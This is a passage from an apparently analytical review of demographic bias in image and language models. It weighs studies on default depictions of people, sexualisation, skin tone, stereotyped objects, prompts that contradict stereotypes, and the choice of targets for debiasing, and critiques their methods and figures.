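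Images of "a person" had an average similarity of 0.64 with images of men, 0.59 with images of women and 0.41 with images of nonbinary people. They were most similar to images of people from the United States (0.77) and Australia (0.74) and least similar to images of people from Ethiopia (0.34) and Papua New Guinea (0.31). The differences between countries are much larger than the difference between men and women, so the results are better evidence that the default "person" is light-skinned and Western than that the default is a man.

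Images from some countries were also much more alike. The variance in similarity was 0.10–0.12 for the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany, Australia and New Zealand, but below 0.01 for Papua New Guinea, Egypt, Bangladesh and Ethiopia.

Ghosh and Caliskan found the sexualised images by accident, when Stable Diffusion's safety filter replaced some pictures with black squares, about 7–10 in every 50 for women from certain countries. They then used a classifier to score how sexualised the images were.

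| Prompt | Average "sexy" score |
|---|---|
| Woman from Venezuela | 0.77 |
| Woman from Colombia | 0.73 |
| Woman from Peru | 0.63 |
| Woman from Mexico | 0.62 |
| Woman from India | 0.39 |
| Woman from the USA | 0.32 |
| Woman from Egypt | 0.28 |
| Woman from the UK | 0.16 |
| Woman from Ethiopia | 0.14 |
| Woman from Japan | 0.13 |

The average "sexy" score was 0.04 for images of men and 0.26 for images of women with no country named. The pattern is mainly about Latin American women, although the study's title refers to women of colour. Ethiopian and Japanese women scored lower than British women, and Egyptian women scored lower than American women. The exact values are doubtful because the classifier's five category probabilities should total 1, but the "sexy" and "neutral" averages for Colombian women alone add up to 1.24. The ranking is probably more reliable.

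### Does the pattern persist?

The default to light-skinned people has persisted more than the default to men. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Gemini generated mostly women when the prompt named no gender, but labelling software still classified nearly everyone in both tested models' images as white.

In *Intersectional analysis of visual generative AI*, Jääskeläinen, Sharma and colleagues (2025) describe the default person in 180 Stable Diffusion XL images as white, able-bodied and masculine-presenting. This seems to contradict Weinmann and colleagues, who got mostly women from the same model for "a person". Jääskeläinen and colleagues interpreted their images qualitatively, and the masculine figures may come from the contrasts they deliberately sought, such as wealth and poverty or citizens and immigrants.

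The newer evidence on sexualisation is mixed. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), participants rated images of women lower for sexual content when the prompt used neutral wording. Negative wording produced more sexualised images regardless of gender. These comparisons concern gender and wording, so they do not show whether current models still sexualise Latin American women more than others.

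The evidence about nationality and clothing is more direct. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, asked DALL·E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview to show people of 206 nationalities doing five everyday activities. People wore traditional dress in 28.4% of the 2,060 images, sometimes when it was impractical for the activity. Each model made only one image per nationality and activity, so the overall rate is more reliable than the result for any one nationality.

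Alsudais also tested three models that score how well an image matches its prompt. The models gave higher scores to images with traditional dress when the prompt named the country, but this gap shrank or reversed when it didn't. Selecting images by these scores would therefore favour traditional dress, on top of any local details a prompt rewriter had added.

### Cars, laptops and teddy bears

A picture of an object can reveal a model's default even when it contains no people. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared prompts such as "car" and "car for women", with an instruction to show one product and no people. They generated 20 images for each combination of eight kinds of object, five image models and ten prompts (one neutral and nine that each named a group), for a total of 8,000 images.

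GPT-4o identified distinguishing features for each model and object, such as a car's body type, and then labelled them in every image. It also labelled four standard features, including colour. One of the researchers checked 1,040 labels and agreed with 92.3% of them. To measure how much naming group g changed an object, the researchers averaged the Jensen–Shannon divergence over its n features:

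BDS(g) = (1/n) Σ JS(P_neutral, P_g)

Here P_neutral is the distribution of one feature under the neutral prompt, and P_g is its distribution under the prompt that names the group. A score of 0 means naming the group changed nothing.

| Model | White | Black | Men | Women | Middle-aged | Elderly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image-1 | 0.253 | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.242 | 0.382 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.279 | 0.322 | 0.306 | 0.324 | 0.240 | 0.320 |
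| FLUX.2 Pro | 0.186 | 0.301 | 0.317 | 0.286 | 0.230 | 0.330 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.239 | 0.247 | 0.189 | 0.251 | 0.196 | 0.264 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.211 | 0.225 | 0.190 | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.214 |

In all five models, objects "for white people" were closer on average to the neutral ones than objects "for Black people". The same was true in 33 of the 40 combinations of model and object. For cars, it was true in three of the five models, but not in Qwen-Image or Stable Diffusion XL. Qwen-Image's objects for Asian people were slightly closer to the neutral ones (0.233) than its objects for white people.

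In every model except FLUX.2 Pro, objects for men were closer to the neutral ones than objects for women were. Clocks account for most of that exception, because FLUX.2 Pro generated a wristwatch for every "clock for men". Without clocks, the gap between men and women shrinks from 0.032 to 0.009.

The results mostly fit markedness, but the words "white" and "Black" make the racial comparison harder to interpret. All 20 of Qwen-Image's cars for white people were white, and all 20 of its backpacks for Black people were black. The model may have treated the group's name partly as the product's colour. A neutral object that was white would then look closer to the version for white people for reasons that have little to do with race.

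Chance also inflates these scores, because even two batches of 20 images from the same prompt would differ. For Stable Diffusion XL, only 18 of 72 differences from the neutral prompt were statistically significant, compared with 70 of 72 for GPT Image-1. These tests compared each group with the neutral prompt, not with other groups, so a small gap between groups, such as Qwen-Image's 0.239 versus 0.247, is weak evidence of a real difference.

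Naming an unmarked group still changed the objects considerably. For example, GPT Image-1's score was higher for men than for Black people. If people already assume that laptops are for men, "a laptop for men" is an unusual request, and a model may treat the extra words as a request for something especially masculine.

Many of the changes reflected stereotypes. FLUX.2 Pro and the newer Nano Banana 2 made every laptop for women rose gold, and GPT Image-1 gave laptops for elderly people larger keys. GPT Image-1 also made all its teddy bears for Black people chocolate brown, although most of those for neutral prompts were tan. Imagen 4 and FLUX.2 Pro drew menstrual cups for "cup for women".

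Choi and colleagues found 852 cases, or 26.6%, in which all 20 images had the same value for a feature. These figures match the number of combinations only if they include the neutral prompts, whose images could be just as uniform. For example, GPT Image-1 made every neutral car a sedan and every car for young adults a hatchback. Naming the group changed which design the model repeated, so the total does not show that naming a group reduces variety.

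### Skin tone and stigma

In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025) studied 93 stigmatised identities, including illnesses, disabilities, religions, ethnic groups and being poor. They generated 50 portraits of each with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, and compared them with portraits of "a person".

They measured skin lightness from 0 to 100, where higher is lighter. They also compared each person's skin colour with the average for that prompt using ΔE, an estimate of how different two colours look to people. On faces, a ΔE of 5 or less is very hard to see.

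| Version | Lightness, stigmatised identities | Lightness, "a person" | ΔE, stigmatised identities | ΔE, "a person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 66.6 | 66.8 | 8.17 | 7.98 |
| 2.1 | 59.5 | 58.1 | 8.37 | 8.39 |
| XL | 57.4 | 58.3 | 4.56 | 4.79 |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that newer versions of Stable Diffusion associate stigmatised identities more strongly with darker skin. But portraits of "a person" darkened almost as much as portraits of stigmatised identities did on average. The association is much clearer for some identities. In Stable Diffusion XL, skin lightness averaged 38.1 for "working class or poor" and 48.9 for seven racial and ethnic identities. It averaged 61.0 for disabilities and 63.3 for people with less than a high school education, both lighter than for "a person".

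Portraits of Black people darkened far more than the others between versions 2.1 and XL, from 45.9 to 32.7, while the average for all the stigmatised identities fell by only about two points. So an overall change in lighting or style is unlikely to explain the larger drop for Black people.

The evidence that stigmatised people look more uniform is weaker. In Stable Diffusion XL, 64.8% of portraits of stigmatised people had a smaller ΔE than the average for "a person". But the share was also above half in version 1.5, at 60.5%, even though the stigmatised identities were slightly more varied on average in that version. A few unusual portraits can raise an average enough to leave most portraits below it, so a share above half does not show that a group is less varied.

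The portraits became more uniform in Stable Diffusion XL whether or not the prompt named a stigmatised identity. The result was similar for racial and ethnic identities, whose average ΔE in Stable Diffusion XL was 5.04, slightly higher than the 4.79 for "a person".

### Skin tone and family income

The low value for "working class or poor" came from a single prompt. Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) provide much broader evidence about class in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*. Colourism is unequal treatment by skin tone, within racial groups as well as between them. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, GPT-5 Image mini and Grok 2 for ID portraits of people in 210 occupations, describing the person in each occupation as coming from either a high-income or a low-income family. A second version of each prompt specified a plain background, a neutral expression and no makeup.

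GPT-5 mini then labelled skin tone in the 2,515 usable images on the ten-step Monk scale, where 1 is lightest. On photographs with known labels, it was wrong by 0.93 steps on average, compared with 1.46 for human raters. The researchers counted steps 1–5 as light.

| Generator | Light skin, high income | Light skin, low income | Average difference on the Monk scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 100.0% | 83.7% | 1.54 steps |
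| GPT-5 Image mini | 97.9% | 59.7% | 1.61 steps |
| Grok 2 | 91.4% | 65.0% | 0.79 steps |
| All three | 96.4% | 69.4% | not reported |

The standardised difference (the gap between the averages divided by the typical spread within each group) was 1.57 for Gemini, 1.82 for GPT-5 Image mini and 0.70 for Grok 2. The first two are very large effects. The stricter wording reduced the difference in steps somewhat, but the confidence interval for that reduction included zero for every generator.

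Because the researchers used the same occupations for both incomes, occupation cannot explain the result. But every prompt named an income, so the study cannot show whether "high-income" made people lighter-skinned than the default, "low-income" made them darker-skinned, or both. Since the generators drew mostly light-skinned people even for low incomes, I expect much of the change came from "low-income", but checking this would require prompts that name no income.

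### Words that set a group apart

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) developed a way to find what a language model adds when it describes a named group. The method doesn't require researchers to choose the stereotypes in advance. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The prompts covered five racial or ethnic groups and three genders, and each model wrote 90 descriptions for each of the 15 combinations.

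The method then finds words that are unusually common for a group. For each word w, it compares the log odds of the word in descriptions of the marked group m and the unmarked group u:

δ(w) = log [odds of w in m] − log [odds of w in u]

z(w) = δ(w) / standard error of δ(w)

The calculation adds word counts from the other descriptions to both sides, so that a rare word does not get an extreme score by chance. A word counts as marked if its z-score is above 1.96. A word counts as marked for Black women only if it passes this test against both white people and men.

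GPT-4's marked words included "strength" and "resilience" for Black people, "petite" and "almond-shaped" for Asian people, and "headscarf" and "religious" for Middle Eastern people. Words such as "culture" and "heritage" distinguished descriptions of several groups from those of white people. None of the top words was negative, but a model that mentions resilience mainly for Black women still portrays them more narrowly.

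The method cannot be used to find out which group is unmarked, because researchers have to choose it first. Cheng and colleagues chose white people and men. Descriptions of white people also had distinctive words, such as "blue", "blonde" and "freckles", so the unmarked group had stock details too.

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to five newer open models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Descriptions of nonbinary, Middle Eastern and Hispanic people generally had more marked words and less varied content, while descriptions of men were among the most varied. "Resilience" was still a marked word for Black women, as was "heritage" for several groups.

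They also compared naming a group with implying it through a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia". Surnames produced fewer marked words in all five models. In one format, OLMo 2 32B responded to English prompts by writing 98.8% of its descriptions of people explicitly identified as Hispanic in another language, but it wrote none in another language when the prompts used surnames instead.

Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, tested 23 recent models in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of a story's main character, such as religion or income, and left 18 others open. Three language models then extracted the character's attributes from about 650,000 stories. The researchers kept statistically significant associations in which a fixed attribute a at least doubled the frequency of another attribute b:

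lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b) ≥ 2

All 23 models associated nonbinary characters with the arts and creative industries, and 12 associated Jewish characters with finance. A quarter of the associations that human raters considered harmful appeared in at least half of the models. The test cannot detect associations with the most common defaults, because no group can double the frequency of an attribute that more than half of all characters already have.

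The language of the prompt also mattered. In most of the statistically significant tests, models produced fewer harmful associations about a language's unmarked groups and more about its protected minorities. Christians, however, drew more harmful associations in languages where they were the unmarked group. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that "Christian" can bring to mind a more specific group, which in English might be, for example, working-class Latin American immigrants.

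### Why the added details differ

A model could make people from a particular country look alike because its training data contains few images of them. Ghosh and Caliskan offer this explanation for the low variety they found for some countries, and Wilson and colleagues suggest something similar for stigmatised identities. Neither study tested the explanation by retraining a model on a different number of images. Scarcity also does little to explain why models make a laptop for women rose gold, since women are not rare in training data.

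Le Jeune and colleagues found no clear relationship in language models between the amount of training text in a language and the number of harmful associations. This is only indirect evidence against a simple effect of data scarcity, because the amount of text in a language is not the same as the amount of text about a group.

Even when a group has plenty of training images, a narrower range of topics in those images could affect what a model adds. LAION associates South Asian men with cricket and Middle Eastern people with Islam, and a model could reproduce these details when a prompt names those groups. This fits well with the traditional dress and religious words that models add. But the strong correlation that Girrbach and colleagues found between LAION and Stable Diffusion concerned which gender appears for a word, not which clothes or settings appear for a named group.

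Captions can narrow the topics further if people name a group mainly when it is the subject of the picture. In an invented example, 10% of the photographs of people from some country show traditional dress. Captions name the nationality in 80% of those photographs and 10% of the others. The share of traditional dress among captions that name the nationality is then:

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 47%

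A model that learned these captions perfectly would draw traditional dress almost five times as often as it appears in the photographs. Adding more photographs captioned the same way would not correct this.

The surname experiment comes closest to testing this explanation. If explicit labels carry associations from texts about identity, implying the group with a surname instead of naming it should produce fewer marked words, and it did. But a surname is also a weaker clue. Lutz and colleagues found that models sometimes classified surnames common among Black Americans as French, so some of the improvement may come from models failing to identify the group. A decisive test would keep the training examples fixed and change only how often their captions name the group.

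Safety tuning, the later training that discourages harmful answers, could explain why the marked words in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were so positive. Cheng and colleagues point out that in GPT-3.5's output, "independent" was distinctive only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people, which look like attempts to counter stereotypes. OpenAI had not disclosed its methods, so they could not test this. Comparing an open model before and after safety tuning would be more informative, but Lutz and colleagues used only models that had already been through later training.

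Researchers have tested a different kind of tuning more directly in image models. Developers often train reward models on people's choices between pictures, then use the scores to improve a generator. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) compared five such models with CLIP and an aesthetics predictor, neither of which had been trained on these choices. The five gave attractive faces higher scores, a pattern the other two did not show. Many of the five started as versions of CLIP, which suggests that the pattern came from the later training, though uneven quality in the edited faces could also have affected the scores.

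*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) examined this effect in generated images, using prompts that named a gender and race alongside everyday objects and activities. Optimising images with reward models increased sexualisation and skin exposure, and made people look more white. This is direct evidence that preference tuning can change what models add once a group is named. Preference tuning cannot explain all such additions, because Stable Diffusion 2.1's images already differed sharply between nationalities. The study did not test the effect of safety tuning.

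## Whether naming the attribute overrides the default

A user who wants something other than the default can ask for it, for example by writing "a woman engineer" instead of "an engineer". If models always followed such requests, a skewed default would only require users to add a few words. But the default also limits what users can get if models follow requests that match it more reliably than requests that contradict it.

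### Early failures

In 2022, image models often failed to follow prompts that contradicted a stereotype. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) found that Stable Diffusion drew dark-skinned faces for "a poor person". Most images for "a white poor person" still showed darker skin, combined with features such as blue eyes. When asked for an African man and his mansion, the model drew a simple or broken-down house.

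OpenAI's DALL·E had similar trouble with the prompt "a disabled woman leading a meeting". The visibly disabled person seemed to be listening to someone else who was in charge. The problem disappeared when the researchers replaced "disabled" with "blonde".

Bianchi and colleagues deliberately chose striking examples, so their results do not show how often such requests fail. Image models of that period also got many ordinary details wrong, so a test can show that the default caused the failures only if it compares each request with one that fits the stereotype in the same scene.

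### One scene, three prompts

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, built a benchmark around this comparison. They took pairs of sentences from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two collections of human-written stereotypes for testing language models, and had a language model turn each pair into three prompts. One triplet is about a mover:

| Type of prompt | Wording |
|---|---|
| Neutral | A mover helping with relocation |
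| Stereotype | A man mover helping with relocation |
| Anti-stereotype | A woman mover helping with relocation |

Qwen-Image drew a man for the neutral prompt. It also drew a man in every image the researchers sampled for "a woman mover".

The researchers started with 4,705 triplets and had Qwen-Image make three images for each prompt. Two vision-language models scored how strongly each image showed the stereotype, from 0 to 5. The researchers then calculated which way each neutral image leaned:

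lean = |neutral score − anti-stereotype score| − |neutral score − stereotype score|

A positive value means that the neutral image is closer to the stereotype image. They kept a triplet if either judge gave it a positive average, which left 1,831. The benchmark covers scenes where Qwen-Image seemed to have a stereotyped default, so its failure rates do not apply to prompts in general.

Some of these defaults arose by chance in the original images. When the researchers generated new images for 300 of the kept triplets, 61.2% leaned towards the stereotype again, compared with 8.7% of a similar sample of rejected triplets.

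### Requests for and against the default

To measure success, Dai and colleagues asked the vision-language model Qwen3-VL which of the two attributes each image showed, or whether it showed neither. The judge did not know which prompt had produced the image. These are the results for Qwen-Image:

| Type of prompt | Image shows the stereotype | Image shows the anti-stereotype | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
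| Neutral | 52.5% | 5.4% | 42.0% |
| Stereotype | 72.0% | 2.7% | 25.3% |
| Anti-stereotype | 16.7% | 48.1% | 35.2% |

Naming the anti-stereotypical attribute raises its share from 5.4% to 48.1%, but requests for the stereotype succeed more often, at 72.0%. Requests against the stereotype also produce the opposite of what the user asked for about six times as often (16.7% versus 2.7%). A second judge, GPT-5.4, answered "neither" more often, but the pattern was the same, with success rates of 54.1% for stereotype prompts and 40.5% for anti-stereotype prompts.

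The researchers then grouped the triplets by how many of their three neutral images showed the stereotype:

| Neutral images showing the stereotype | Triplets | Stereotype prompts that succeeded | Anti-stereotype prompts that succeeded | Anti-stereotype prompts that produced the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 667 | 37.7% | 38.9% | 2.8% |
| One or two | 398 | 80.9% | 53.3% | 12.4% |
| All three | 765 | 97.3% | 53.5% | 31.0% |

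The gap between the two kinds of request grows from almost nothing to 44 points because stereotype prompts become almost certain to succeed. This is unsurprising when the model draws the stereotype even when the prompt doesn't specify it. Anti-stereotype prompts do not succeed less often when the default is stronger. Their success rate is about the same in the last two rows and lower in the first, where the attributes may be harder to draw or recognise.

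A strong default changes how anti-stereotype prompts fail. Without a default, about 95% of the failed images show neither the requested attribute nor the stereotypical one, but with the strongest default, two-thirds of the failed images show the stereotype. This supports the prediction that when a prompt against the default fails, the model will return the default.

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which was not used to select the triplets, gave similar results. Stereotype prompts succeeded 61.6% of the time and anti-stereotype prompts 33.0%. In scenes where this model's own default was strongest, the rates were 96.4% and 37.8%, and 47.6% of the anti-stereotype prompts produced the stereotype instead. Where it had no default, both kinds of prompt succeeded about 27% of the time.

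These results link failed requests to strong defaults, but they do not show that the defaults cause the failures. A shortage of training pictures of women movers, for instance, could produce both. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change a model's default without adding such pictures and then repeat the same requests.

### What the success rates cover

Some attributes are almost impossible to show in a picture. One triplet asks for "a gay man" or "a straight man" painting on a canvas, and no viewer could reliably tell the images apart. Dai and colleagues found that, for socioeconomic status, disability, sexual orientation and nationality, both explicit prompts in a triplet succeeded from the same starting noise at most 12% of the time. The judges also chose "neither" for more than 70% of the neutral images in these categories, so a low rate of stereotyped images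 there does not mean that the model avoids the stereotype. Leaving out the 151 triplets in these categories hardly changes the result for the strongest defaults, where 54.2% of anti-stereotype prompts then succeed.

The remaining categories also include hard cases, such as "a dumb chess player" and "an atheist serving meals". The category names come from the original datasets and do not always match the attribute in the prompt. For example, a triplet labelled "gender" contrasts wealthy gentlemen with homeless ones, and one labelled "race" contrasts impoverished Eritreans with wealthy ones. The 48.1% is therefore not the success rate for prompts that name a person's gender or race.

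The neutral prompts are also less neutral than a phrase like "a photo of a mover". Another language model checked 300 of the original triplets and found that only 37% of the neutral prompts had no cue for either side. The explicit prompts keep the same scene, so a request can fail because it conflicts with the rest of the sentence. For example, a bowl of spaghetti may suggest an Italian even when the prompt asks for an American.

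Dai and colleagues also gave the neutral prompts to two closed models. On the scale from 0 to 5, the average stereotype score was 3.49 for OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and 3.16 for Google's Nano Banana 2, compared with 3.39 for Qwen-Image and 3.22 for Stable Diffusion 3. The newer commercial models' defaults are therefore about as strong as those of the other two in these scenes. Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of all requests and 44.0% of those in the race category, so its average covers only the requests that produced an image.

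The researchers did not give the explicit prompts to either closed model. GPT Image 2 matched the neutral prompts in 99.6% of its images, compared with 87.5% for Qwen-Image. GPT Image 2 might also be better at following requests that contradict a stereotype, but this experiment did not test this.

### When naming works

For portraits of one person, naming visible attributes can work almost every time. Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*, asked HiDream-O1-Image for headshots of people working in medicine. They sorted the images into 16 combinations of gender, age and race:

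| Prompt | Combinations that appeared in 1,000 images |
|---|---|
| No attributes named | 3 of 16 |
| Instruction to choose a combination at random | 5 of 16 |
| One combination named in each prompt | 16 of 16 |

When the prompt named no attributes, every person generated was a young woman who appeared white, Black or Hispanic, but when it named a combination of attributes, the image matched 97.4% of the time. A very strong default can therefore be easy to override, at least when the attributes are visible and the picture contains little else.

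Asking for variety worked much worse than naming a group. The instruction to choose at random still produced only women. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) found similarly uneven results when it used prompts to diversify images of people in various occupations. DALL·E 3 already drew mostly women in several of the occupations, and the prompts led it to draw only women as chief executives and software engineers. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) observes that models do better with an explicit term such as "firewoman" than with a word such as "pope", which only implies who should appear.

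### Scenes with several people

Specifying attributes had some effect on HiDream's images of groups, but far less than on its portraits. Jiang and colleagues asked it for medical scenes with three adults and specified the mix of genders, ages and races. Only 21.9% of the images had the right mix. If the model had drawn each of the three people as reliably as it drew a single person (97.4%), about 92% would have been right. If it had ignored which of the eight possible mixes the prompt asked for, about 8% would have matched by chance, since 62.4% of the images showed one of the eight.

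One likely cause is that image models mix up the features of different people in the same image. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, call this semantic leakage. They cite a test by Wan and Chang in which over 74% of DALL·E 3's images of two people with contrasting identities showed gender stereotypes about occupations. The same model could draw a person against the stereotype when that person appeared alone.

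The best-known failed request also involved two kinds of people. In *The Lancet Global Health* in August 2023, Arsenii Alenichev and colleagues described trying to reverse the image of the white doctor who saves African children. According to a summary by the Ethox Centre at Oxford, they used Midjourney 5.1 with prompts such as "Black African doctor is helping poor and sick White children, photojournalism".

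Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs* (2023) reports that Midjourney could draw Black African doctors or white suffering children separately, but almost never together. In more than 350 images, the children were almost always Black, and Alenichev estimated that the doctors were white in 22 of them. A separate set of requests for traditional African healers produced the only image of a Black person caring for a white child.

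By these figures, Midjourney followed the request for Black doctors in about 94% of the images. When it failed, it usually made the children Black too, rather than making the doctors white. Leakage could explain this, as could training photographs in which African doctors mostly treat African children. Alenichev said that it was not a rigorous study, and the reported figures don't include the reverse request, for white doctors with Black children.

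The follow-ups provide even weaker evidence. AlgorithmWatch's *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others* describes a test in which Midjourney, Kandinsky and Adobe Firefly were prompted for a Ghanaian doctor and a child in an Oslo hospital. None of them produced a dark-skinned doctor with a light-skinned child in 16 attempts. The prompt implied skin tone without stating it, though the testers say several other prompts gave the same result.

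*Artificial intelligence, real racism* (Sadki, 2026) describes a talk Alenichev gave in February 2026. Midjourney again failed when given a plain request for Black African doctors helping white children. A more complex prompt eventually worked, but further versions of the image drifted back towards a white doctor and Black children. Sadki gives no counts, model version or test dates. Nobody seems to have published a systematic repeat of the test on the latest commercial models, so it is unclear whether they still fail.

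### Requests that change something else

A model can draw the person as prompted and still get other parts of the picture wrong. When Bianchi and colleagues asked for a wealthy African man and his house, the word "wealthy" put the man in a suit but did not change the house. An audit that only checks whether the man looks African would count this as a success.

The benchmark of movers and chess players checks only the named attribute, so a woman mover who stands and watches while others carry the boxes still counts as a success. Other researchers have found that naming a group changes objects, clothes and settings, as in the rose-gold laptops for women.

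Behaviour can change too. In their study of emergencies, Tang and colleagues named the gender, age or skin tone of a bystander and recorded whether that person helped:

| Attribute | Share of bystanders who helped |
|---|---|
| Gender | Women 55.6%, men 61.5% |
| Age | Young 55.6%, middle-aged 61.6%, older 64.9% |
| Skin tone | Light 62.8%, medium 62.3%, dark 66.9% |

Men helped more often than women, with the largest difference in physical intervention. The six-point gap is modest, and the AI judges that labelled the images agreed with human labels on physical intervention about 91% of the time. Older people and people with dark skin rarely appeared in these scenes by default, but when the prompt named them, they helped more often than the others. So when a user asks for a group that a model rarely draws, the model does not always give that group a passive role.

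### Who has to specify

People who want something other than the default have to do extra work. Where Qwen-Image's defaults are strongest, a stereotype prompt would need about 1.03 attempts per successful image, compared with 1.9 for an anti-stereotype prompt. These averages assume that every prompt in the group has the same chance of success. In practice, some requests work at once while others, such as the one for a woman mover, fail every time, and users then have to find another way to get the image.

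Michigan Public reports that the Nigerian filmmaker Malik Afegbua asked Midjourney for elegant older Africans on a fashion runway and got people in tattered clothes. He succeeded after adding about 40 reference pictures, including some he had edited by hand. The Milwaukee Independent made 48 images of Ezekiel Gillespie, a nineteenth-century Black voting-rights campaigner, and none showed him as clearly Black despite explicit prompts.

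Even an ordinary portrait can require a long description. Tucker (2026), in *Inclusive AI Images for Learning*, recommends naming details such as body type, since models tend to draw slender people, and gives a sample prompt of eight lines. Naming a detail does not always work. When Tucker asked Nano Banana for a left-handed woman writing with her left hand, it drew her writing with her right.

Users also have to notice a default before they can correct it. Someone who expects a mover to be a man may never think to mention gender. A user who just wants a varied set of people has to choose the groups and write a separate prompt for each. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that developers cannot expect ordinary users to take this much care.

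### Can software find the missing request?

A system could take over some of this work by working out which stereotype a prompt is likely to produce and steering away from it. Dai and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on Qwen-Image's neutral prompts. In one, Qwen3-VL rewrote the prompt to make the image less stereotypical. In the other, the researchers shifted the prompt's embedding, e:

e′ = e + 2 · [embedding(anti-stereotype) − embedding(stereotype)]

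They scored the results with a measure that also penalises images that no longer match the prompt:

S = 100 × mean of Y · (1 − b/5)

Here b is the stereotype score, and Y is 1 if the image still matches the neutral prompt and 0 if it does not. Qwen-Image scored 27.4 without any correction. The table shows how the score changed when the methods had different information about the stereotype:

| Information about the stereotype | Rewriting | Best steering method |
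|---|---|---|
| None | −0.8 | not tested |
| Closest match in the benchmark's list | +2.9 | +1.8 |
| Closest match, leaving out the correct entry | −1.2 | −1.7 |
| The correct stereotype | +8.6 | +9.5 |

The rewriter needed a hint about which stereotype to correct. Without one, it described the mover as a professional in work attire, which still left gender unspecified. When given the correct stereotype, it added "regardless of gender".

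Searching the list found the correct stereotype for only 40% of prompts, and similar subjects often had different stereotypes. For an army commander, the correct contrast was intimidating versus kind, but the closest other entry was smart versus scruffy clothes. A real system would also receive prompts whose stereotypes are not on any list, and the third row suggests it would do slightly more harm than good on those prompts.

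Steering with the correct stereotype gave the best result, lowering the average stereotype score from 3.39 to 1.99, but the share of images that matched the prompt fell from 87.5% to 67.5%. The measure gives full credit to an image that contradicts the stereotype. A model that drew every mover as a woman could therefore score very well, so a higher S does not mean a more balanced default.

The gains also depend on the judge. Qwen3-VL both rewrote the prompts and scored the images, so the researchers had another model, InternVL3, rescore the images for 297 triplets. It agreed that the corrections reduced stereotyping but found no significant improvement in S:

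| Method, given the correct stereotype | Change in S, Qwen3-VL | Change in S, InternVL3 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | +6.1 | −1.9 (−5.6 to 1.6) |
| Steering with the two attributes | +7.5 | +1.9 (−1.4 to 4.9) |
| Steering with the two explicit prompts | +13.5 | −2.5 (−6.0 to 0.9) |

InternVL3 is independent but not necessarily more accurate. On 300 images that twelve people had rated, its scores correlated with theirs at 0.46, compared with 0.76 for Qwen3-VL. It also gave the uncorrected images low stereotype scores, which left less room for improvement. Both judges' scores support the claim that the corrections make images less stereotypical, but they lead to different conclusions about whether that is worth having fewer images that match the prompt.

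## Whether debiasing methods hold up

Debiasing changes the model's defaults, so that users don't have to specify attributes such as gender or race. Whether it has worked depends on which mix of people the model should produce.

### Which distribution to aim for

The simplest target is an equal share for every group. The best argument for it is that "a nurse" names only a job, so the prompt gives no reason to favour anyone. Google takes this position in *Imagen 3* (2024), where it says it wants images to reflect that anyone can be a doctor or a nurse. Equal shares work badly for a historical army, because the model would show half of Napoleon's infantry as women.

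Matching real-world shares avoids that error if the figures come from the right period. It also keeps pictures from misleading people about the world, because someone who sees a hundred generated nurses gets a roughly accurate idea of who does the job. This approach is harder to justify for modern nurses. If 88% of a country's nurses are women, men appear in about one picture in eight, and the pictures reproduce the effects of whatever kept men out of nursing.

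A third option is to choose group attributes based on context. The model would follow history for Napoleon's infantry, follow Japan's population for a group photo in Japan, and vary people when nothing in the prompt points to a group. This is probably closest to what a human illustrator does, and it would have prevented Google's images of Black Vikings. But the model then has to infer a mix of people from a single word. If it takes "Japan" to mean that everyone is East Asian, it will never draw a foreign colleague in a Tokyo office. Context also doesn't settle how to depict a nurse, because people disagree about whether the 88% figure is a fact about the setting or a pattern to correct.

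The remaining option is to ask the user. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a system in which the user chooses equal shares for each group, the shares found in a country or the world, or their own numbers. A language model then splits "a doctor" into prompts such as "a doctor with light skin" and "a doctor with dark skin" in those proportions. This makes the choice visible and lets users choose different targets, but it helps less when each user wants only one picture. A thousand clinics could each reasonably accept a picture of a woman for a leaflet about nursing, and all thousand leaflets would then show women. The developer also still has to pick a default target for users with no preference.

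The same output can match one target perfectly and be far from another. The distances in these invented examples are total variation distances, where 0 is a perfect match:

| Output | Distance from equal shares | Distance from the setting's own shares |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses, 88% women, as in the workforce | 0.38 | 0 |
| Infantry in 1810, all men | 0.50 | 0 |
| Group in Japan, 98% East Asian, five racial categories | 0.78 | 0 |

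Researchers often leave the choice of target distribution open. *FairGen* (2025) presents a method that accepts any target, and the paper treats the definition of a fair one as out of scope. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) argue in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* that absolute equality may not always be ideal. Yet nearly all the results below use equal shares. Shen and colleagues' main measure of bias is the gap between the two genders' shares. On this measure, a model that matched the nursing workforce exactly would score 0.76 and look more biased than Stable Diffusion 1.5, which averages 0.67 across occupations before any debiasing.

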